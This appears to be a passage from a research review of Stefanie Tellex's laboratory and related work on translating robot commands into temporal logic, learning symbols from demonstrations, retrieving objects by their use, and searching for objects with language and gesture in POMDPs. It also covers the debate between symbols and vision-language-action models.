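Lang2LTL needs a map with labelled places. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), which Tellex and Konidaris co-wrote, introduced LIMP, a system that removed that requirement. The robot first records images of its surroundings. An LLM then turns the instruction into a formula whose propositions include skills and descriptions, such as being near "the whiteboard in front of the green toy". A vision model finds only the objects the formula mentions. The team tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. On the 39 that combined spatial descriptions with conditions over time, LIMP succeeded on 79%, while an LLM planner and a code-writing LLM each succeeded on 38%. The advantage disappeared on simpler requests. On one set of 25 with complicated wording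 but little temporal structure, the LLM planner scored 96% and LIMP 76%.

The "safety chip" uses LTL to restrain a robot whose actions an LLM chooses. Yang, Raman, Shah and Tellex presented it in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, which they first posted in 2023. As Quartey and colleagues describe it, the system translates safety constraints from English into LTL, human experts verify the formulas, and the system enforces them as the robot works. "Never enter the kitchen", for example, becomes G ¬kitchen. The formula's state machine fails on any step into the kitchen, so a program can block that step no matter why the LLM proposed it.

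### Uptake of the methods and data

Other groups have made more use of this line of work than of the reward functions. The clearest example is *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (Pan, Chou and Berenson, 2023), from the University of Michigan. All three of its test datasets came from Tellex's laboratory (the two from 2018 and the drone commands of Oh and colleagues), as did both systems it used for comparison. Its method generates formulas automatically, turns them into stilted English and has an LLM paraphrase the result. With at most 12 human annotations per dataset, it reached 69% to 81% accuracy, while the 2018 network trained on the same synthetic data reached 22% to 53%. With the full human data, the gap shrank to two to four percentage points.

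Pan and colleagues also found that, in the Cleanup World dataset, nobody had documented what the symbol X stood for and some workers had mistaken one colour for another. LIMP, a later project at Brown, draws the examples in its prompts from the Michigan dataset.

Chen, Gandhi and colleagues at MIT and Harvard similarly borrowed from the laboratory for *NL2TL* (2023). They tested their translator on the laboratory's data, used the 2018 network as a baseline, and took the term "lifted" from a 2021 paper by Eric Hsiung, Liu, Patel, Tellex, Konidaris and others. Their model reached close to 95% accuracy with 200 to 500 examples from a new domain, about a tenth of what the baseline needed. The paper also misplaces credit for the 2015 work on reward functions, because its reference lists only the last four of the nine authors, including Tellex but omitting MacGlashan and Littman.

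By 2025 the laboratory's datasets had become too easy. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) report that NL2TL scores 99.9% on both the 2015 and 2018 data when placeholders have already replaced the propositions in the sentences. They describe both datasets as limited in language and logic, and they built a benchmark with three new settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. The best complete system got only 46% to 60% right on this benchmark. It translated the logic almost perfectly but often failed to connect phrases to the right conditions, for instance by not linking "the long chair" to a bench.

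Lang2LTL handles that step with its map database, but English and colleagues neither test nor cite Lang2LTL. This suggests that the laboratory's early data and baselines were used more widely than its most capable system, though LLMs soon made the 2018 network itself obsolete.

### When the formula is wrong

A planner can guarantee that a robot's plan satisfies a formula, but not that the formula means what the person meant. For example, a table of sample commands in the 2018 paper pairs "Go to the blue room but avoid the red room" with ♦B ∧ ¬□R, where ♦ and □ are other ways of writing F and G. This formula means "eventually be in the blue room, and don't stay in the red room for ever", so a robot could pass through the red room and still satisfy it. The correct formula is ♦B ∧ □¬R. The mistake may be confined to the printed table, since the team's real robot did avoid rooms on request. But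 most of these studies mark a translation as correct if it matches a reference formula, so a model that reproduces a mistake in the reference is still marked correct.

In a subtler case from LIMP, the instruction is to bring a toy to a whiteboard while watching out for another robot, but the formula forbids being near that robot only at the moment of arrival. The planner happens to be stricter and treats the area around the other robot as an obstacle for that whole leg of the trip.

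There are two promising ways to catch such errors. Quartey and colleagues translate the steps of the task back into English and let the user correct them, so a non-expert can check the formula. This works only if the user notices the mistake. English and colleagues pair each formula with one sequence of events that should satisfy it and one that shouldn't. A route through the red room would show the error in the 2018 formula, but someone has to supply the routes.

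Better language models have not solved the problem. In a more recent paper that Tellex co-authored, adding one-sentence constraints to planning tasks halved the performance of LLMs. This is a concern for any system that relies on an LLM to write the formula, because constraints are the main reason for using LTL.

### Gopalan and Liu afterwards

Gopalan's 2019 thesis treats goals, guidance and constraints as parts of the single problem of turning an instruction into a plan. By the time the review appeared in January 2020, Gopalan had moved to the School of Interactive Computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology but was still publishing with Tellex.

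Before Lang2LTL, Liu had worked on two related projects. One was the 2021 paper on lifted formulas. The other was a 2022 paper on transferring a robot's skills between tasks specified in LTL, which Liu wrote as first author with Rosen, Konidaris, Tellex and others. Liu still publishes with Tellex, so it is too early to look for a research programme independent of the laboratory.

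## Learning the words and objects a robot can be told about

A reward function or an LTL formula can refer only to things the robot has symbols for, and in most of the laboratory's systems a person had written those symbols by hand. If the programmer supplied symbols only for chairs, blocks and rooms, the robot can't fetch a mug, however well it translates the request. Tellex raised a similar objection in an interview with the AI Institute (now the RAI Institute), a robotics research organisation where they were then working full-time. They said the symbolic list of things a robot can do is "very limited", so even a robot with a powerful LLM can do very little. They hoped to go from robots with five or ten skills to robots with a thousand, and expected this to take a lot of data.

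*A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ranks recent systems by how much structure people built into them. Tellex and David Watkins of the AI Institute are among its co-authors. The ranking runs from symbols to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network learns to use in place of words or images. Systems that use logic, such as Lang2LTL, are at the symbolic end, followed by those that use planning languages, program code and fixed lists of skills. Networks that turn a command directly into gripper positions are near the other end. Logic can express "avoid the red room" in a short formula, but a robot can't follow the formula until something connects the symbol for the room to the actual room.

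### Symbols from demonstrations

A robot could instead learn its symbols from experience. In 2020, *Simultaneously Learning Transferable Symbols and Language Groundings from Perceptual Data*, by Gopalan, Rosen, Konidaris and Tellex, described a system that does this from demonstrations. The team drove a wheeled robot through five parts of an office building and recorded 75 short trips, including the robot's movements and the readings from its lidar, a laser sensor that measures the distance to nearby walls. Online workers watched video from the robot's camera and wrote 913 commands that might have produced the trips.

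A program first cuts each trip wherever the pattern of movement changes, then groups the pieces that look like the same skill. Nobody sets the number of skills in advance. Here the program found three: going straight, turning left and turning right. It then compares the lidar readings from the moments when each skill ended. Going straight sometimes ended in front of a wall and sometimes in the middle of a long corridor, so those readings form two clusters. The program trains a classifier for each cluster to decide whether a new reading belongs to it, and this classifier is the symbol. The robot learned five symbols, which the researchers could recognise as the end of a corridor, an intersection, the end of a right turn and two versions of the end of a left turn.

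Each trip is now a short sequence of symbols, and a recurrent network learns to translate commands into such sequences. "Left at the end of the hallway" becomes "end of corridor" followed by "end of left turn". In a new place, the robot still needs a map, but nobody has to label it. The robot looks for a point on the map that matches the first symbol, plans a route there and does the same for the next symbol.

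Konidaris supplied the central idea. To plan with a skill, a robot needs to know the states in which the skill can start and those in which it will end. In 2018, Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez showed that a robot can learn these sets of states by running its skills, and can use them as its symbols. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2020) points out that symbols learned this way are tied to the task in which the robot learned them, and instead defines symbols by what the robot senses around it. A symbol such as "a wall just ahead" keeps its meaning from one building to the next, unlike a pair of map coordinates.

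Gopalan and colleagues say that their method of turning skills into symbols is similar to the 2018 method, and that the main difference is the translation from English. The translation half of their system continued the laboratory's earlier work on translating commands. Symbol learning is the last part of Gopalan's 2019 thesis.

On commands left out of training, the network produced exactly the right sequence 75.7% of the time. The paper's baseline of random sequences, which scored 0.41%, is very weak, because the trips showed only five behaviours and picking one of them at random would be right about a fifth of the time. The network scored 96.5% on recordings of a car in a residential neighbourhood, but those came from just ten drives showing three behaviours.

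The researchers blamed much of the office robot's error on left turns, of which they had recorded only ten. Half ended in an open corridor and half in a short one with a wall ahead, so the program learned two symbols where most people would use one word. It had over 20 right turns to learn from and merged them into a single symbol.

There is less evidence that what the robot learned transfers to new places. The team gave it three short commands in a corridor it had not seen, at least 10 centimetres wider or narrower than any in training, and it carried out all three. It also followed a longer command that mentioned a wall with an art print and a water fountain. None of its five symbols could represent either object, so it presumably relied on the turns and the walls.

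This method learns symbols from far less data than an end-to-end network would need, but someone still has to choose what to demonstrate. All five symbols are about corridors, so a robot trained this way couldn't act on a request for a mug.

### Asking for an object by its use

*Robot Object Retrieval with Contextual Natural Language Queries* (Nguyen, Gopalan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that handles commands such as "hand me something to cut", where the robot may never have seen the right object and may not know its name. Tellex was the senior author.

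The team needed examples of which objects go with which verbs. They extracted over 20,000 verb-object pairs from Wikipedia, but many were useless, such as "file suit", where "suit" means a lawsuit. They checked the list by hand and kept 655 pairs, covering 50 verbs and 216 kinds of object. They then used templates to turn the verbs into commands and took the photographs from a standard image collection.

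An existing vision network converts each photograph into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, and a recurrent network learns to convert each command into an embedding of the same length. Training moves the embedding of "give me something to cut" closer to those of pictures of cleavers and hatchets, and further from those of pictures of objects that don't go with the verb. Given five photographs, the system picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the command's, without having to name the object.

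| Test, with five objects to choose from | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Kinds of object not seen in training | 62.3% |
| The same, with an unknown noun in the command | 53.0% |
| Household objects from a standard robotics collection | 54.7% |
| People, on the first kind of command | 78.0% |

The 53% figure is for commands like "give me the dax to cut", where "dax" stands for any word missing from training. The system has to ignore the noun and rely on the verb, which lowered its score by about nine percentage points. It did well on verbs whose objects look alike. After training on cleavers and hatchets, it correctly chose scissors, a fork and a spoon for cutting. It did worse on "play", which applies to objects as different as harps and volleyballs.

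Some of its mistakes are debatable. It offered a mustard bottle as something to eat, and the researchers later agreed they should have counted this as correct. The score for people also suggests that the answer key was imperfect or some photographs were unclear.

The team also ran the system on a robot arm, which handed over the right object in all four tasks, including a bottle shaped like a cartoon character. But a person had first cut each object out of the camera image by hand, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how the system would handle a cluttered table. The system is also still limited to a fixed list of verbs. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on objects and nouns it had not seen in training, but they did not test it on new verbs.

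### Searching with words and gestures

In these tests all the candidate objects were in view. In a house, the robot may have to look for the mug, and there may be three of them. He, Tellex and Liu (2026), in *LEGS-POMDP*, treat this as a POMDP. The robot's probabilities for where the target might be make up its belief, and it updates them after each action *a* and observation *o*:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

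Here b is the old belief and b′ is the new one. T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and the sum includes all the ways of reaching s′. Z is the probability of the observation if s′ is the true state. The sign ∝ means the robot rescales the results to add up to one. In this system the target stays still, so the sum leaves the probabilities of its possible locations unchanged and only Z affects them.

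Suppose a cup is either on the desk or on the shelf, and the robot gives each a probability of 0.5. Its owner points roughly towards the shelf. People might point like that 60% of the time when they want something on the shelf and 20% of the time when it is on the desk (these numbers are invented). Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the shelf and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the desk. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.75 for the shelf and 0.25 for the desk.

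The robot now looks at the shelf and sees no cup. If the cup is there, the camera might miss it 20% of the time. If the cup is on the desk, the camera will correctly report no cup on the shelf 90% of the time. The new products are 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for the shelf and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for the desk, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. The robot should now try the desk but not rule out the shelf.

LEGS-POMDP gets its values of Z from language, gesture and vision. For a pointing gesture, it averages the lines from the person's eye, shoulder and elbow to the wrist and centres a cone on the averaged line. Locations near the centre of the cone get higher values. On a set of annotated recordings, the cone's direction was off by 14.4° on average, compared with 17.0° for the best single line. According to Brown University's *What can dogs tell us about how robots can locate objects?* (2026), the cone drew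 on a study Ivy He did with Madeline Pelgrim, of the university's dog laboratory, on how people point and how dogs interpret pointing.

On the real robot, one program outlines the objects in the camera image, and GPT-4o picks the one that fits the request. Nobody has to list the objects in advance. A planner then simulates possible sequences of moves and looks, and chooses when to announce that it has found the target. It gets a reward for identifying the target correctly and a small penalty for each step.

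The main test took place in simulated grids of up to 20 by 20 squares, with obstacles and similar-looking objects.

| Instruction | Found the target | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 162 |
| Gesture | 62% | 123 |
| Language | 71% | 96 |
| Language and gesture | 89% | 77 |
| Wrong gesture | 17% | 91 |
| Wrong language | 9% | 96 |
| Conflicting language and gesture | 2% | 59 |

Combining words and gestures clearly helped, but a wrong instruction was much worse than none because it made the robot confident about the wrong object. This could matter a lot in a home, where people misspeak and point carelessly. The system has a weight for each kind of evidence. Lowering the weights on language and gesture would reduce the effect of wrong instructions, but would presumably make the robot slower when the person is right.

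Brown University reports that a physical robot found the correct object nearly 90% of the time, but the paper gives the 89% figure only for simulation. The team ran the system on a Spot robot and showed it completing a search, but the paper gives no success rate for those trials. The robot's actions were still a short fixed list: moving, turning, looking and declaring the target found. LEGS-POMDP therefore widens the range of objects a person can mention, but leaves the robot's skills as limited as Tellex had complained they were.

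### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a command and outputs robot movements, without a hand-written list of objects and skills. The name comes from Google's RT-2, which appeared in 2023. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a test in which researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, and it moved the can towards her photograph. Her face had never appeared in the robot's training data, but the model had learned about her from the internet and connected that knowledge to a movement, without anyone writing a symbol for her.

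By 2026 this had become the main approach in industry. In *Why Robotics is a Pre-Paradigm Field*, Tellex and Watkins (2026) describe the usual method as training a model on internet images and text, training it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, and letting it improve by practising. They list Physical Intelligence, Skild, Figure, 1X, Generalist, Google DeepMind and Tesla as companies pursuing some version of it.

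Siddharth Karamcheti, who worked in the laboratory as an undergraduate on commands at different levels of detail and on DRAGGN, later helped build such a model. He is third in the author list of OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model from 2024. The laboratory may well have encouraged his interest in language and robots, but OpenVLA doesn't use the laboratory's reward functions or formulas.

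Karamcheti's work on Vocal Sandbox as a graduate student at Stanford deals more directly with learning a vocabulary. Stanford HAI's *Making Robots Real Partners in Daily Life* (2024) describes a robot arm that asks about words it doesn't know. If it can't identify "the toy car", the user clicks on the car in an image. If it doesn't know "pack", the user can define it as picking up the car, going to the gift bag and letting go. An LLM translates the commands into code, and the robot shows its plan and waits for approval. Vocal Sandbox keeps the discrete, readable symbols that Tellex's group used, but lets the user add to them during the task.

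### The case for each side

Cohen and colleagues defend symbols mainly on grounds of data and safety. A system that only has to translate a command into a formula has less to learn, because it can leave mapping and motion to existing programs. A planner can also check the formula before the robot moves. Their survey cites an industrial standard that allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous operation, and they see no clear way to prove that current neural networks meet it. But a proof about symbols only helps if the robot's sensors connect them to the right things. A robot told never to enter the nursery may still go in if it mistakes the nursery for a study.

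The case for embeddings is that people will always ask for something the designer didn't anticipate. A network trained end to end has no fixed vocabulary and can improve with more data. The survey acknowledges that more data and larger models may eventually prove better, but questions where the data will come from, since the internet has far more text than recordings of robots. What a network learns on one robot also often doesn't carry over to another without further training.

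Cohen and colleagues also argue that models such as RT-2 benefit from symbols because they choose among discrete movements. This is too broad a use of the term. A small gripper movement is discrete, but nobody would ask for it by name, and a planner couldn't use it to check a rule about the nursery. The survey is more convincing about systems such as SayCan, in which an LLM chooses from a fixed list of skills. These systems do depend on symbols, and their designers often say little about how they chose the list.

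Tellex's position has moved towards learning from large amounts of data, but they have not settled on it. At the AI Institute they worked on foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, for navigation and skills. The Humans To Robots Laboratory also lists two 2025 papers on learned manipulation and reinforcement learning with Tellex as last author.

In 2026 Tellex and Watkins published a chapter in *Designing an Intelligence*, a book that Konidaris edited. According to the summary in the Humans to Robots Laboratory's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, they compare LLMs to calculators for words and deny that these models are truly intelligent, even though they can write sonnets on demand, as Turing proposed in 1950. Tellex and Watkins therefore reject language without a body as a sufficient test of intelligence. They consider robotics "the grand challenge of AI", according to the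 laboratory's *Substack*. Their objection is to relying on text alone, so a vision-language-action model, which controls a body, could in principle meet it.

In their June 2026 post, Tellex and Watkins call those models "the current bet many of us are making" and say that they might be the field's organising theory. They might also be "dephlogisticated air", the name Joseph Priestley gave to oxygen because he had isolated it without understanding what it was. Tellex had earlier considered POMDPs the closest thing to a general theory of robotics, because they cover a robot's observations, actions and goals. No algorithm can solve every POMDP, but Tellex compares them to the programming language Python, which has the same problem in theory and is still useful. Tellex describes much of the group's work as finding structure that makes particular POMDPs manageable.

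### What became of the 2020 papers and their authors

The evidence that other groups have used the two 2020 papers is much weaker than the evidence for the laboratory's LTL datasets. A survey by Cohen and colleagues cites the work on learned symbols as a way to avoid hand-written vocabularies, but Tellex co-wrote both the survey and the work it cites. *Learning Planning Abstractions* (2024) has a similar aim, learning abstract actions with guidance from language. It cites a 2011 paper by Tellex and others as an example of giving instructions in LTL. This appears to be the paper on Generalized Grounding Graphs. If so, the citation is a mistake, because that method doesn't use LTL. Both 2020 teams released their code, and Nguyen and colleagues also released their verb-object pairs, so other groups could have reused this work, but the releases don't show that any did.

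Rosen's 2023 paper with Konidaris, Tellex and others continued these ideas within the group, extending learned symbols to robots that both move around and handle objects. The robot starts with skills, such as grasping, and with symbols for when they work. The method separates the conditions about location from the rest, so the robot can work out where to stand for each skill in a new room. A real robot used this method to prepare coffee after a few minutes of learning the room. This research is closer to Konidaris's earlier work than to Tellex's, since the symbols are for planning and the paper's abstract doesn't mention language.

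Nguyen kept working on language and objects. A longer version of the 2020 paper appeared in a journal in 2022, and in 2023 Nguyen, Rosen, Tellex and Vladislav Hrosinkov published a method for object search in which the robot's model of its own vision depends on the words of the request. Nguyen taught artificial intelligence at Brown before finishing the doctorate and is now an assistant professor at Haverford College. Nguyen describes the goal of this research as building robot assistants for homes and offices, with a focus on how they understand language and what they see.
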